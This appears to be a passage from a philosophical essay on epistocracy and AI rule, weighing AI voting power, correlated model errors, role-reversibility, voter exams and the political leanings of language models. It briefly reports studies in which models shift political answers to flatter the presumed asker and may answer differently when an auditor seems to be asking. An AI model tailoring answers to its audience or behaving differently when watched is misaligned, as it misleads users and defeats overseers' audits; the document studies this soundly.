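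Different models also make many of the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined over 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. On another set, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company had more errors in common. More accurate models did too, even when they came from different companies and had different designs, which suggests that better models may not be good at catching one another's errors.

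Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into an equivalent number of independent voters. If the errors of k voters have an average correlation of r, the group is equivalent to k/(1 + (k − 1)r) independent voters. Kohli gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent voters, and adding equally correlated models could not have raised that number above about 2.6. The majority was right 72.0 percent of the time, and the best single model 71.8 percent. If the models had been independent, with the same individual accuracy, the majority would have been right about 94 percent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time.

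Ten human answers per question were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent voters across Kohli's three sets of language questions. This suggests people's mistakes are also correlated, but less so than the models'. The comparison favours people, though, because the "correct" answers were the majority answers of 100 human annotators. Judging whether one sentence implies another is also very different from choosing a government, where party loyalty and propaganda may make people's errors more alike.

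Other tests give mixed results. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. In *SLMJury* (2026), which used small language models to mark answers as right or wrong, the best panel of three beat the best single model by only 0.06 percentage points. However, *Measuring Public Participation in Local Government* (2026) combined three automated methods of identifying members of the public who spoke at council meetings. The majority was right 87.7 percent of the time, more often than any single method. Between 24 and 30 percent of each method's errors were unique to it, so the other two could correct them.

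In Li and Hai's model, each system has accuracy p, and every pair has a correlation c between the hidden scores behind their votes. However large the panel, the majority's error rate cannot fall below Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (2026) proves that the same limit applies in a similar model, and that perfectly correlated systems do no better together than one alone. Models from different families had an average correlation of about 0.6. At that level, even a very large panel of systems that are each wrong 20 percent of the time would still be wrong about 14 percent of the time.

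The formula gives more encouraging results for more accurate systems. With the same correlation, systems that are each wrong 1 percent of the time could reduce their joint error rate to about 0.13 percent. But Kim's results suggest that such accurate systems might have a higher correlation, which would make the improvement smaller.

### Having a vote without having any power

A citizen's share of the votes can also be a poor guide to their influence. In the Council of the European Economic Community between 1958 and 1972, Luxembourg had one of the 17 votes. A Commission proposal put to a weighted vote needed 12 votes to pass, and every other country had an even number of votes. The others could therefore never have exactly 11 votes in favour, so Luxembourg's vote could not change the result.

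Suppose five citizens have one vote each, an AI system has several, and a proposal needs more than half of all the votes to pass. The Penrose–Banzhaf measure of a voter's power is how often that voter would decide the result, across all the ways the other voters could divide.

| AI's votes | Votes needed | Divisions in which one citizen decides | Divisions in which the AI decides | What the five citizens can do together |
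|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 5 | 6 of 16 | None | Pass or block any proposal |
| 4 | 5 of 9 | 2 of 32 | 30 of 32 | Pass or block any proposal |
| 5 | 6 of 10 | 1 of 32 | 31 of 32 | Block proposals but not pass them |
| 6 | 6 of 11 | 0 of 32 | 32 of 32 | Nothing |

When the AI has four votes, the citizens can still pass any proposal if they all vote for it, but each citizen has only a sixth of the voting power they had without the AI. When it has five, they need its support to pass anything, and it needs the support of at least one of them. With six, the AI can pass or block every proposal alone. The citizens can still vote and the law still counts their votes, but they have no more influence over the result than if it had taken their votes away.

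Six votes would clearly break Mill's rule that people with extra votes must never outweigh everyone else. With five, the AI could not outweigh the citizens, but it could veto anything they wanted to do. With four, it could do neither, which would satisfy the rule.

Nitzan and Paroush's formula contains no such limit. If the five citizens have competence 0.55, their combined weight is 1.00 and the AI's is 4.60, so the AI would decide every vote. With 100,001 independent citizens of the same competence, the formula and Mill's rule agree, because the citizens' combined weight of about 20,000 far exceeds the AI's. The formula and the rule disagree again if the citizens share enough errors that the AI should outweigh them all.

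The difference arises partly because Mill does not assume that everyone has the same goal. He wants educated voters to be strong enough to prevent the uneducated majority from making laws in its own interest, but too weak to do the same. Nitzan and Paroush's voters have no conflicting interests, so they don't need this protection. If people vote for different goals, a vote may show what the voter wants rather than what the voter believes is best for everyone, and there may be no common standard of accuracy by which to weight it.

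Following Mill's rule need not reduce accuracy much. The five citizens alone would be right about 59 percent of the time if their errors were independent. Adding an AI with four votes would raise this to about 97 percent, and letting the AI decide alone would raise it only to 99 percent.

In a large electorate, plural voting could provide almost all the benefit of the AI. Suppose the AI has 12,000 votes alongside the 100,001 citizens whom misleading evidence pushes towards the wrong option in one case out of ten. When the citizens split by about 55 to 45, the AI's votes decide the result, so the group is right about 99 percent of the time, as often as the AI alone. But the citizens can still outvote the AI if at least 56,001 of them oppose it. Mill thought the best position for any group was to be "strong enough to make reason prevail, but not strong enough to prevail against reason".

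His rule alone would not guarantee such a balance, because it would also allow the AI to have 100,000 votes, one fewer than the citizens have together. The citizens could then overrule the AI only if they were unanimous. A useful limit would have to let a realistic majority of citizens overrule it. So even in the example most favourable to replacing voters, accuracy is a reason to add the AI's votes to the citizens' votes, but not to take the citizens' votes away.

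## What changes when rulers do not live under the laws they make?

A citizen who loses her vote under epistocracy will still pay the same taxes and live through the same recessions as the people who keep theirs. An artificial sovereign would do neither. In a defence of epistocracy, the interests that rulers share with everyone else do three separate jobs:

1. Motive: rulers who live under their own laws have a selfish reason to make good ones.
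2. Information: they learn from their own lives what those laws are like.
3. Liability: they impose on others only what they also impose on themselves.

### Rulers who mean well

Mill says that each person is "the only safe guardian of his own rights and interests", which is partly a warning about selfish rulers. Vandamme calls it voluntary misrule when rulers knowingly put their own interests ahead of other people's. He expects an epistocratic council to be prone to it, because its members would not answer to the whole public and lobbyists would try to capture them. Brennan's remedy is a large council. When one member's vote rarely decides anything, members gain little by voting selfishly and are more likely to vote for what they think is the common good.

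Rulers who live under their own laws have a selfish reason to make good ones. An AI system that means well doesn't need that reason to govern well. But this gives AI rule an advantage over epistocracy only if we have some reason to assume good will in a machine and not in a council.

The assumption of good will also has to hold over time. Rousseau says in *The Social Contract* (1762) that a people can want what one man wants today, but cannot promise to want whatever he will want tomorrow, because nothing guarantees that they will go on agreeing. Developers retrain and replace AI systems, so we would have to assume the good will of every later version too.

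### What it is like to live under a law

Mill's argument applies even to rulers who mean well. He thought the Parliament of his day, in which the working classes had no direct share, sincerely wanted to help them and was if anything too generous. Yet he doubted that even one leading member of either House saw any merit in the workers' side of a strike. He thought the workers' view was sometimes as close to the truth as the employers', though he did not claim it was usually closer, and that Parliament ignored it anyway.

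According to Mill, well-meaning rulers can overlook the interests of people without power, or notice those interests but see them "with very different eyes". An AI system might overlook very little. If it could read every accident report, medical record and complaint about an employer, it would know more about working conditions than any member of Parliament.

Vandamme gives Mill's claim a weaker and more plausible form. He accepts the evidence that people often defend their own interests badly, but argues that nobody else can be trusted to do better. Even rulers who aim at the common good will misjudge it, because their social position limits what they know and because everybody absorbs stereotypes. This argument is strong against rule by a council of graduates but weaker against rule by an AI system that has learned from people in every social position, though the system may also have learned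 their stereotypes.

It is harder to judge an interest as the people who have it would. Records can show how many miners have lung disease, but a ruler must also decide how much cheaper coal must be to justify one more case. The wages miners accept for dangerous work are some evidence of how they weigh the risk. But a poor man may take a risk for little money because he needs it, not because he minds the disease less than a rich man would. A legislator who has never been down a mine has the same difficulty, although she has at least been ill and short of breath. The AI would have to work out what those experiences are like from what people say and do.

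The AI would also depend on people continuing to give it information. Vandamme points out that elections and parties carry information from the public to its rulers. People who cannot change a decision have less reason to organise, or even to work out what they want. If the AI gave more weight to those who reported stronger feelings, people would have a reason to exaggerate, whereas a voter who exaggerates still has only one vote.

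Rulers also learn something about how much a law hurts when thousands of people risk prison by refusing to obey it. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) grants that AI agents that draft, interpret and enforce the law might produce more consistent laws, but warns that perfect enforcement could make it impossible to resist unjust ones, including by civil disobedience. An AI that made refusal impossible would lose this evidence of the harm its laws do.

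These are reasons for an AI ruler to consult people, protect unions and tolerate protest, but they don't show that it would need to let people vote. Vandamme doubts that an epistocratic council would listen for long, because its members would tend to trust the knowledge that got them selected, but an AI with good judgement would presumably know when it needed to ask. So a ruler's need for information gives citizens a strong claim to be heard but only a weak claim to decide.

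### Could the judge be the defendant?

Even an AI that means well and knows exactly what each law is like to live under would never have to obey one. The legal scholars Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson think something similar matters in court. In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), they argue that judgment should be "role-reversible", meaning that the people who judge could find themselves being judged in the same way. A juror lives under the same criminal law as the defendant and could one day face a jury herself. In their view, this lets her see herself in the defendant's place and makes the verdict a form of self-rule. They don't claim that juries arose for this reason, but they count it among the best reasons to keep them. They would accept robot judges and jurors once there are robot defendants.

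Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023), in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, say that this argument gives a reason to keep some human judgment even if machines become superior "in every utilitarian sense". They add that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that nobody could automate mercy even in principle.

In *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) replies that role-reversibility matters because of the ends it serves. Human judges may have to be vulnerable to their own decisions to achieve those ends, but AI judges might achieve them in another way. For example, if the purpose is to make judges careful, a machine that is already careful does not need to be at risk of being tried itself.

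People might also object to unequal burdens for their own sake. If an expedition leader halves everyone else's rations but eats a full dinner, the others have a complaint even if the cut was necessary, because he could go hungry with them and chooses not to. That complaint does not apply to a machine, which cannot go hungry. This suggests that fairness between ruler and ruled is not the main thing people would lose under AI rule. Self-rule is harder to replace, because even if a machine's laws are fair, the people living under them have not imposed those laws on themselves.

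In one way, role-reversibility suits legislation better than trials. Most jurors will never stand trial, but a voter who supports a lower speed limit has to drive more slowly as soon as it takes effect. Rousseau thinks voting on general laws is fair because each voter "submits to the conditions he imposes on others". He thinks this fairness disappears when citizens decide about a particular person, because they are then judging something foreign to them. He therefore attributes to lawmaking the quality that Brennan-Marquez and Henderson attribute to jury trials.

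In another way, it suits legislation less well. A judge has to obey the law against burglary, but she may not try the man who burgled her house. Courts can therefore require a judge to be subject to the rule and also to have no stake in the case. Legislators decide the rule, so anyone who is subject to it has a stake in the decision. The argument from mercy also loses force, because mercy responds to one person's circumstances, which a general law cannot foresee. A legislature can write in exemptions, but it has to leave mercy to the people who apply the law, who could remain human even if an AI wrote the law.

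### A vote on conscription

Many laws bind only some of the people who vote on them. For example, a country that fears an invasion might consider conscripting everyone between 18 and 25, who make up a tenth of its adults. The decision could rest with a 19-year-old student who knows little about defence, a 60-year-old retired defence analyst, or an AI system that understands defence better than either.

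| | Student | Retired analyst | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of defence | Poor | Good | Best |
| Would have to fight | Yes | No | No |
| Would pay for the army | Yes | Yes | No |
| Would live under an occupation | Yes | Yes | Not as a citizen would |

The analyst has more in common with the student than the AI does, but he is just as safe from the part of the law that could kill her. An epistocracy that gave him extra votes for his knowledge would give more power to someone the law exempts.

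An invented example shows how this could affect the result. Suppose an occupation would reduce each adult's wellbeing by 100 units, and conscription would cut the chance of one from 10 percent to 5 percent. The lower risk is then worth 5 units to each adult. If the extra taxes reduce each person's wellbeing by 1 unit, everyone gains 4 units before we count the loss from serving, which is c units for each conscript and nothing for anyone else. Since a tenth of adults would serve, the average gain is 4 − c/10, and the law does more good than harm if c is below 40.

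If c is 10, the student loses 6 units, the analyst gains 4, and the average adult gains 3. A student who voted in her own interest would reject a law that was good overall. If c is 60, the student loses 56 units and the average adult loses 2, but the analyst and everyone else over 25 still gain 4, and together they could pass a harmful law by nine votes to one. An impartial AI that knew c would support the law in the first case and oppose it in the second.

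So people who live under a law may still vote badly on it, and may be unable to protect themselves even with a vote. But the right answer depends on c, and the AI would have to learn c from people who have served or might have to. If it estimated 30 when the true figure was 60, it would pass the harmful law by mistake. The calculation also only adds up gains and losses. Someone could reasonably think it unfair to burden a tenth of the population so heavily, even if the total were slightly positive.

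Suppose c is 10 and everyone agrees the burden is fair. The student might still ask why she should risk her life on the orders of something that risks nothing. Rousseau says citizens owe the state their lives in wartime because they have lived in safety on the condition that all of them must fight when the country needs them. The analyst can tell her that he once ran the same risk for other people if he was conscripted at 19, but not if the law is new. The AI could never say this about itself, but it could remind her that other citizens are running the same risk for her. Citizens can owe one another a duty to fight whether or not the lawmaker shares it. This would not satisfy Rousseau, because he thinks a law must come from all the citizens as well as apply to all of them.

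It is reasonable to demand that the people a law binds have a share in making it. We cannot also demand that every voter be subject to every law, because then hardly anyone could vote on maternity leave or prison conditions. Universal suffrage meets the first demand, although in the example it does little for the young, who are outvoted nine to one. Restricted suffrage might not meet it if few people under 26 passed the exam, and an AI ruling alone would not meet it for any law.

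### Hiring an outsider

In the conscription example, the AI does well partly because it has nothing to gain or lose. People had similar hopes for Diella, the AI system that Albania's prime minister added to his cabinet in 2025 to fight corruption. Lenz and Gramatikov's *When Robots Start Running the Show* describes the attraction as a minister who has no personal agenda and takes no bribes, but suggests this may be too good to be true.

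The hope is much older than computers. Rousseau writes that finding the best laws for a nation would take a superior intelligence that understood all human passions without feeling any. Its happiness would not depend on ours, yet it would be willing to concern itself with our happiness. This is close to the AI we have been assuming. Rousseau concludes that "it would take gods to give men laws", but he notes that most Greek cities asked foreigners to draw up their laws, as Geneva and several Italian republics did later.

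Rousseau's lawgiver only drafts the laws. Lycurgus gave up the throne before he gave Sparta its laws, and the decemvirs, the commission that drew up laws for early Rome, told the people that no proposal could become law without their consent. Rousseau separates drafting laws from holding power partly because a ruler who also wrote the laws would use them to serve his own passions. An AI without such passions would remove that worry. But he also thinks that only a free vote can show whether a proposal matches the general will, meaning what the citizens want for their common good. That reason applies to an AI as much as to a foreign lawgiver.

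Rousseau also says that ordinary people cannot follow a lawgiver's reasoning, so lawgivers have claimed that their laws came from the gods. The people then accept the laws freely, in a sense, but without having judged them. An AI lawgiver might create a similar problem if the public approved whatever it proposed because of its reputation for intelligence.

Medieval Italian cities went further and hired outsiders to govern. *Le istituzioni politiche* (Piergiovanni 2012) covers this period in Genoa, when a podestà replaced the consuls who had led the city. The consuls were local men with relatives and rivals there, whereas a podestà came from elsewhere, usually served for a year or less, and faced an audit of his conduct before he could leave. Feuding families who would never have accepted rule by one another could accept rule by an outsider.

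The podestà shows that an outsider can be useful because he has no part in local quarrels, and that a ruler need not belong to a city permanently to govern it. His role also conflicts with a strict version of role-reversibility, since he judged citizens of a city that was not his own. But he lived there during his term and the city could punish him afterwards, so he was more exposed to its laws than an AI would be.

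The podestà also had much less power than an artificial sovereign. He mainly enforced the city's existing statutes, while councils of citizens controlled changes to them, and the city could hire someone else the following year. This makes him a reasonable precedent for employing an AI system as an administrator, or perhaps a judge, on a short contract. A precedent for AI rule would be a city that appointed a podestà for life, let him write the statutes and did not audit him.

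## Does the worry about who gets selected lose force?

An epistocracy has to decide who may vote, and the usual proposal is a test of political knowledge. In *The Demographic Objection to Democracy* (2020), Brennan reports that in surveys measuring this knowledge, white people tend to score higher than black people, the rich higher than the poor, and men higher than women. A test would therefore give more power to groups that already have more of it.

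The worry about who gets selected is known as the demographic objection, and it includes two complaints. The distributive complaint is that shifting power towards advantaged groups is unfair, however they use it. The selection complaint is that people who pass the test may share biases that cancel the benefit of their knowledge, so they would govern no better than everyone else.

In *Why Not Epistocracy?*, Estlund raises the worry about who gets selected against Mill's proposal to give educated people extra votes. He accepts that a well-educated population tends to rule more wisely than a badly educated one, but denies that the educated part of a population must rule more wisely than the whole. If the people who sought education were more racist than others, their racism could undo the good that education did. He counts this among the best reasons for rejecting the literacy tests that kept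 many poor black citizens in the American South from voting until the Voting Rights Act of 1965 banned the tests.

A government could try to correct the imbalance by giving extra votes only to a sample of educated people with the right proportions of each race, class and gender. Estlund replies that the sample might still contain too many people with some bias that nobody can measure, or that nobody has thought of. He doesn't claim that it would, but he thinks a reasonable suspicion is enough, because political power must be justifiable to every reasonable point of view.

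### Why knowing more may not mean voting better

Ingham and Wiens, in *Demographic Objections to Epistocracy*, extend the selection complaint far beyond race, class and gender. They think the case for a voter exam must run roughly as follows:

1. The knowledge that the exam measures makes a person more likely to vote correctly.
2. So people who have this knowledge are more likely to vote correctly than people who lack it.
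3. An electorate chosen by exam has a larger share of people with this knowledge.
4. So the average voter in that electorate is more likely to vote correctly than the average voter under universal suffrage.

Even if knowledge helps people vote well and an exam would select people who have it, it doesn't follow that the people selected would vote better than everyone else. To say that knowledge helps is to compare a person's vote with how the same person would vote without the knowledge, whereas an exam selects between different people. Statins, for example, reduce the risk of heart disease, but people who take them may still be at higher risk than people who don't, because people usually take statins when their risk is already high.

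As Brennan says, most people have little incentive to study the candidates. Ingham and Wiens suggest that many who study them anyway do so because they want to win arguments or enjoy finding support for what they already believe. An exam on the parties' policies might therefore select for partisanship.

An example shows how this could go wrong. Suppose Party A would govern better than Party B. Of every 1,000 citizens, 400 are partisans, who mostly support Party B, and the other 600 have no strong loyalties. Knowing enough to pass the exam raises anyone's chance of voting for the better party by ten percentage points. Three quarters of the partisans pass, but only a sixth of the others do.

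| Group | Citizens | Chance of voting for the better party |
|---|---|---|
| Partisans who pass | 300 | 40% |
| Partisans who fail | 100 | 30% |
| Others who pass | 100 | 70% |
| Others who fail | 500 | 60% |
| Everyone who passes | 400 | 47.5% |
| Everyone who fails | 600 | 55% |
| All citizens | 1,000 | 52% |

Knowledge improves everyone's vote, yet the people who pass the exam vote worse than those who fail. If millions of people voted in these proportions and made their mistakes independently, Party A would almost certainly win under universal suffrage and Party B under the exam.

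Now suppose Party B is the better party and nothing else changes, so knowledge makes people ten points more likely to vote for B. The people who pass the exam choose correctly 72.5 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for all citizens. If each party is the better one half the time, the average exam voter is right 60 percent of the time and the average citizen 54 percent. But the majority of exam voters is right in only one of the two cases, while the majority of all citizens is right in both.

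With other numbers, the exam would improve decisions. To find out which numbers are realistic, we would have to know which party was better in many real elections, and people disagree about that. Ingham and Wiens therefore conclude only that we have no reason to expect an exam to improve decisions, not that it would make them worse.

This can happen even if the people who pass are not prejudiced or selfish. In another of Ingham and Wiens's examples, members of a dominant racial group are more likely to go to university and so to pass an exam in economics. Minority voters distrust Party B because it has tolerated racism, or they like Party A because it has old ties to the unions and they work in unionised jobs. If Party A happens to be better, the exam excludes voters whose loyalties would have led them to support it.

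The argument does not imply that the public should vote on how to build bridges. Engineers may be richer than other people, but wealth probably doesn't affect which of two designs someone thinks is safer, and a panel can exclude engineers with a financial interest in either design. In politics, almost anything about a person might affect how they vote.

### Can epistocracy avoid the problem?

Brennan thinks neither complaint succeeds. In *Does the Demographic Objection to Epistocracy Succeed?*, he argues that some forms of epistocracy avoid the worry about bad results, and that the worry relies on "questionable empirical assumptions" when applied to the others.

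Brennan also points out that advantaged people vote at higher rates in existing democracies, even where voting is compulsory. He ranks eight systems by how little extra power they give the advantaged. The simulated oracle and the enfranchisement lottery come first, followed by democracy with compulsory voting and then democracy with voluntary voting. But the expert veto, plural voting and restricted suffrage all rank below democracy, so on his own account the forms of epistocracy that rely most directly on exams do worse.

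Kuljanin (2019), in *Why Not a Philosopher King and Other Objections to Epistocracy*, replies that not using a right is different from not having it, just as choosing not to marry is different from being legally barred from marrying. He adds that many people would fail the exam because they are poor or marginalised, so the exam would reward those who benefited from that injustice.

Ingham and Wiens doubt that even Brennan's two best systems avoid the problem of who gets selected. The simulated oracle cannot correct for traits that its survey misses, such as ambition, which may affect both what people know and how they vote. López-Guerra's lottery avoids the problem if everyone drawn takes part, but Brennan adds a test at the end of the lessons, and partisans may try harder than others to pass it.

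When the demographic objection is raised against the remaining forms, it often assumes that people vote selfishly. Brennan cites evidence that most people vote for what they think is the common good, which is a good reply to the fear that rich voters would enrich themselves. But the numerical example doesn't require anyone to be selfish, and Kuljanin notes that people's biases also shape their ideas of the common good.

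A better exam might screen out biased people as well as ignorant ones, as Gibbons (2022) proposes with his "refined selection mechanisms". For example, it could test whether people accept evidence against their own party. That might detect careless reasoning, but not a loyalty that leads a careful reasoner to the wrong party.

### The same doubt applies to democracy

Suppose a country already had a voter exam, and reformers wanted to abolish it because people know their own interests best. Opponents could reply that the new voters' ignorance might cancel this advantage, and the reformers could not prove them wrong. A similar objection applies to giving young people extra votes to protect the long-term future, because young people will live with the consequences for longer but may also be less mature. Ingham and Wiens accept that their argument gives no reason to favour universal suffrage.

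Used in this way, the selection complaint protects whatever system a country already has. It does not affect arguments from justice. Denying women the vote was wrong even if nobody could show that their votes would improve the results.

A democracy considering AI rule would therefore need good evidence that the AI would govern better. But if a country had prospered under an AI ruler for a century, the same reasoning would count against bringing back elections.

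### When no group gains votes

AI rule gives no group of citizens more votes than another. A surgeon and a cleaner both lose their votes, so the complaint that a voter exam favours the surgeon no longer applies. The people who control the AI might gain a great deal of power, but that inequality is different from the one between citizens who pass an exam and those who fail it.

Part of the distributive complaint remains, because a vote is one of the few political resources that poor and rich citizens have in equal amounts. If an AI ruler consulted the public, people with money, education and free time would probably submit more evidence and present it better. The AI could correct for this, but poor citizens would have to rely on it to do so.

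The worry about selection still applies in a different form. We have assumed that the AI judges better than citizens do, but a country would still have to work out which system does. It would presumably use tests, and the training that helps a system pass them may also shape its political opinions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) cites research finding that language models start near the political centre and move left when developers train them to follow instructions. Going to university might similarly improve someone's exam results and change their politics.

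A high score would also not show that an AI is politically competent. In *Finding the Epistocrats* (2022), Kogelmann argues that political competence requires moral knowledge and the motivation to act on it, as well as the knowledge an exam can measure. An AI that answered every economics question correctly could still give too little weight to people's freedom.

### Whose opinions do language models reflect?

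Most studies find that language models lean left. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) describes two studies from 2025. Röttger and colleagues found that when models wrote English texts about disputed issues, they took positions closer to those of American Democrats than to those of Republicans. Ceron and colleagues found that most of the political content in English training data leaned left.

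*PoliticsBench* (2026) tested eight models in 20 role-playing scenarios and scored them from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal). Seven scored between 19 and 39. The eighth, xAI's Grok, leaned slightly right on average, but its scores varied too much for the difference from zero to be statistically significant. *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (2026) compared models' predicted votes with real parliamentary votes and found that leading models leaned left or towards the centre and were biased against right-wing conservative parties.

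Barmettler shows that the result can depend on the kind of question. He gave 66 models a questionnaire that Swiss politicians complete before elections, and compared their answers to 67 of the questions with those of 184 members of parliament. All the models were left of the parliament's average. They tended to agree most with the Social Democrats and the Greens, and least with the right-wing Swiss People's Party. A model's country of origin made no detectable difference, though other researchers have found that Chinese models are more favourable to centralised government.

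He then had leading models vote on 48 Swiss referendums held from 2021 to 2026, using the government's official summaries. One model refused to vote almost every time. Of the other eight, five agreed most with the Centre party, and none agreed most with the Social Democrats or the Greens. Models that were further left on the questionnaire did not reliably vote further left in the referendums, although eight models are too few to rule out a connection.

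Some models had biases that a left–right scale would miss. Grok voted yes in only 3 of the 48 referendums and a model from the French company Mistral in only 8, and both rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates. When Barmettler put the questions in Switzerland's four national languages, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 gave consistent answers 98 percent of the time, but the Mistral model only 50 percent. A country that let the Mistral model decide might get different laws depending on whether officials consulted it in German or French.

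GPT-5.4 also matched the public's decision in 97.9 percent of the referendums, compared with 60.4 percent for Grok. GPT-5.4's training data may have included many of the results, so its high score may not reflect good political judgement. Agreeing with the majority also doesn't show that a decision was correct.

A model's apparent politics can depend on who seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, collected 30,990 responses from six leading models to three sets of political questions, changing only what the person asking said about themselves, and found that the answers shifted to suit that person. Some of the left-wing bias in earlier studies may therefore come from models tailoring their answers to a presumed researcher. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) notes that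 the results also vary with the topic, the question's wording and the local context.

A conservative has as much reason to doubt a left-leaning AI as a factory worker has to doubt an electorate of graduates, even though none of these studies shows that the models are wrong. A left-leaning model would make better decisions than a neutral one wherever the left was right, just as the partisans in the example improved the result when Party B was better.

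The AI's bias may also do more damage. Even if most people who pass an exam share a bias, the electorate still includes others who disagree and may persuade them. A single AI would apply the same bias to every decision. Choosing a different AI might not help much, since Barmettler found that leading models from different families agreed with one another more than politicians from the same party did.

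Developers could retrain a model until its opinions matched the average citizen's. However, the reason for giving it power was that it judged better than the average citizen, and the retraining might remove some of its correct opinions.

### Who writes the exam, and who trains the model?

Someone also has to write the voter exam. Kuljanin argues that the exam writers would have to know more than the people they test, so choosing them would require a harder exam, written by people who know even more, and so on. Brennan suggests that the public could choose the criteria, since people know what they want in a voter just as they know what they want in a doctor. Kuljanin replies that patients may know they want a doctor who understands medicine, but they can't test whether she does.

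There may be nobody qualified to write the harder exam for an AI system, because if it judges politics better than any citizen, its examiners know less than it does. They could still check its predictions about unemployment or crime against what happened, but they could not easily check whether it was right to accept more of one to get less of the other.

The people in charge of a test may also abuse it. In *Epistocracy and the Problem of Political Capture*, Gibbons calls it "selection capture" when a government designs the exam to empower its own supporters. A party popular with pensioners, for instance, could ask about pensions and leave out student loans, or change the pass mark.

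Gibbons thinks critics exaggerate this danger. Courts could strike down a biased exam, as American courts have sometimes struck down electoral districts drawn to favour one group. Opposition parties could also predict the questions and help their supporters prepare. But courts may refuse to intervene, and choosing questions that your supporters can already answer is much easier than teaching millions of people the answers. He concludes that capture is still a serious problem, but that epistocracy shares it with many other institutions, including laws on speech, immigration and taxes.

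An AI ruler could be an even more attractive target for rigging than a voter exam, because the people who choose its training data, rate its answers, write its instructions or install its updates might be able to change its decisions directly. A government that rigs an exam still has to win the votes of the people who pass. Opposition parties could also respond to a rigged exam by helping their supporters to study, which would not work against a rigged AI.

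Whether a rigged AI would be easier to detect than a rigged exam depends on what outsiders can see. After an exam, anyone can read the questions and compare the pass rates of different groups. A change to an AI might affect only a few decisions, such as those about one company's taxes. But auditors with a copy of the previous version could give both versions the same 10,000 cases and look for differences, which nobody could do with an electorate. They would have to disguise the test, because Törnberg and Schimmel's results suggest that a model may answer differently when the questions seem to come from an auditor.

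Brennan would make the simulated oracle's raw data public so that newspapers and political scientists could check the calculations. Publishing an AI ruler's full code and instructions would allow similar checks, but they would reveal less. The oracle's regression has a limited number of coefficients, and a critic can see how much each one changes the result. If the AI ruler were a large language model, running it again would confirm that it gave a particular answer but wouldn't show why.

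A rigged AI should be easier to repair than a rigged electorate, but someone has to order the repair. If the developers kept an earlier version of the AI, they could restore it within hours. Replacing a rigged exam might take years, because only the voters it selected and the government they elected could change it. Those voters could still elect a government that would write a fair exam, whereas under AI rule only the AI or the people who controlled it could order the repair.

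## Do objections from equality lose force when no citizen ranks above another?

A voter exam divides citizens into people who may rule and people who may not. Many critics object to the division itself, however well the government performs. Estlund argues that nobody can justify the division to everyone it affects, because people can reasonably disagree about who is wise. Others, including the American philosopher Niko Kolodny, argue that unequal power makes some people inferior to others, which is wrong even if the laws are good. AI rule would take away everyone's vote and so rank no citizen above another, which seems to answer both objections.

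### Estlund's test

Estlund's case depends on the qualified acceptability requirement. In the version that Lippert-Rasmussen discusses in *Estlund on Epistocracy*, one person has no authority over another, and no right to coerce them, unless there is a justification acceptable to every qualified point of view. Estlund uses "qualified" as a deliberately bland substitute for "reasonable". He leaves most of its meaning open, but he holds that an objection can be mistaken and still be qualified, and that it isn't qualified just because somebody holds it. A man who rejects a constitution because it doesn't make him king, or because it gives too much power to the fairies, has no qualified objection. Estlund thinks that someone who denies that the pope is an authority on morality does have one, even if the pope is such an authority.

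The argument against epistocracy then runs as follows:

1. Political power needs a justification that every qualified point of view could accept.
2. The justification for epistocracy is that some citizens are wiser than others about what the polity ought to do.
3. Whichever citizens someone puts forward as wiser, a qualified point of view can deny that they are.
4. So the justification fails, even if those citizens really are wiser.

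The third premise is hardest to defend against Mill, because nearly everyone agrees that education helps people govern. Estlund relies here on the demographic objection.

Estlund sums up the result as a ban on "invidious comparisons among citizens". Defenders of AI rule need no such comparison, because they can say that the surgeon and the cleaner are equally unwise beside the machine. But the ban follows from a broader requirement, which Estlund states in *Why Not Epistocracy?*, that ruling arrangements must be justifiable to the people they rule. This requirement covers AI rulers too. People also disagree about whether a machine can be wise about justice at all, and it isn't crazy or vicious to doubt it. Estlund's objection therefore also applies to AI rule, as long as the requirement is sound.

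### Is the requirement too demanding?

Lippert-Rasmussen argues that the requirement does not rule out unequal votes. He imagines a country where almost everyone is a Nazi. Estlund doesn't count a Nazi's point of view as qualified, so the Nazis' refusal to accept the superior wisdom of their few decent neighbours would not matter, and the requirement would allow those few to have more power than everyone else. Lippert-Rasmussen doesn't regard this as a defect in the requirement, but he argues that once Estlund disqualifies some people's views, he needs to explain why he stops there. In a referendum on schools, for example, a country might give teachers extra votes and disregard the objections of people who know nothing about schools. It could do the same for judges in a referendum on criminal justice. A citizen might then have more power than others on one question and less on the next.

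Lippert-Rasmussen also proposes a "coherence requirement", under which an objection to one of two options is not qualified if the objector must accept one of them and has no reason to think that the other escapes a similar objection. Suppose a country has to choose between equal and unequal votes, and someone objects to unequal votes because the people with extra votes might share a bias that nobody has discovered. The whole electorate might have an undiscovered bias as well.

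In *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, Mulligan defends a similar principle, which he calls the viability constraint. Under this constraint, an objection based on reasonable disagreement is sound only if it does not rule out every plausible form of government. He thinks Estlund's objection fails this test because critics can also use it against democracy. They can reasonably suspect that voters' shared biases cancel whatever accuracy a large electorate gains from its size. As evidence, Mulligan cites the economist Bryan Caplan, who argues that the public underestimates the benefits of markets, of dealing with foreigners and of saving labour, and is too pessimistic about the economy. He also cites studies which found that racism lost Barack Obama a significant number of votes in 2008.

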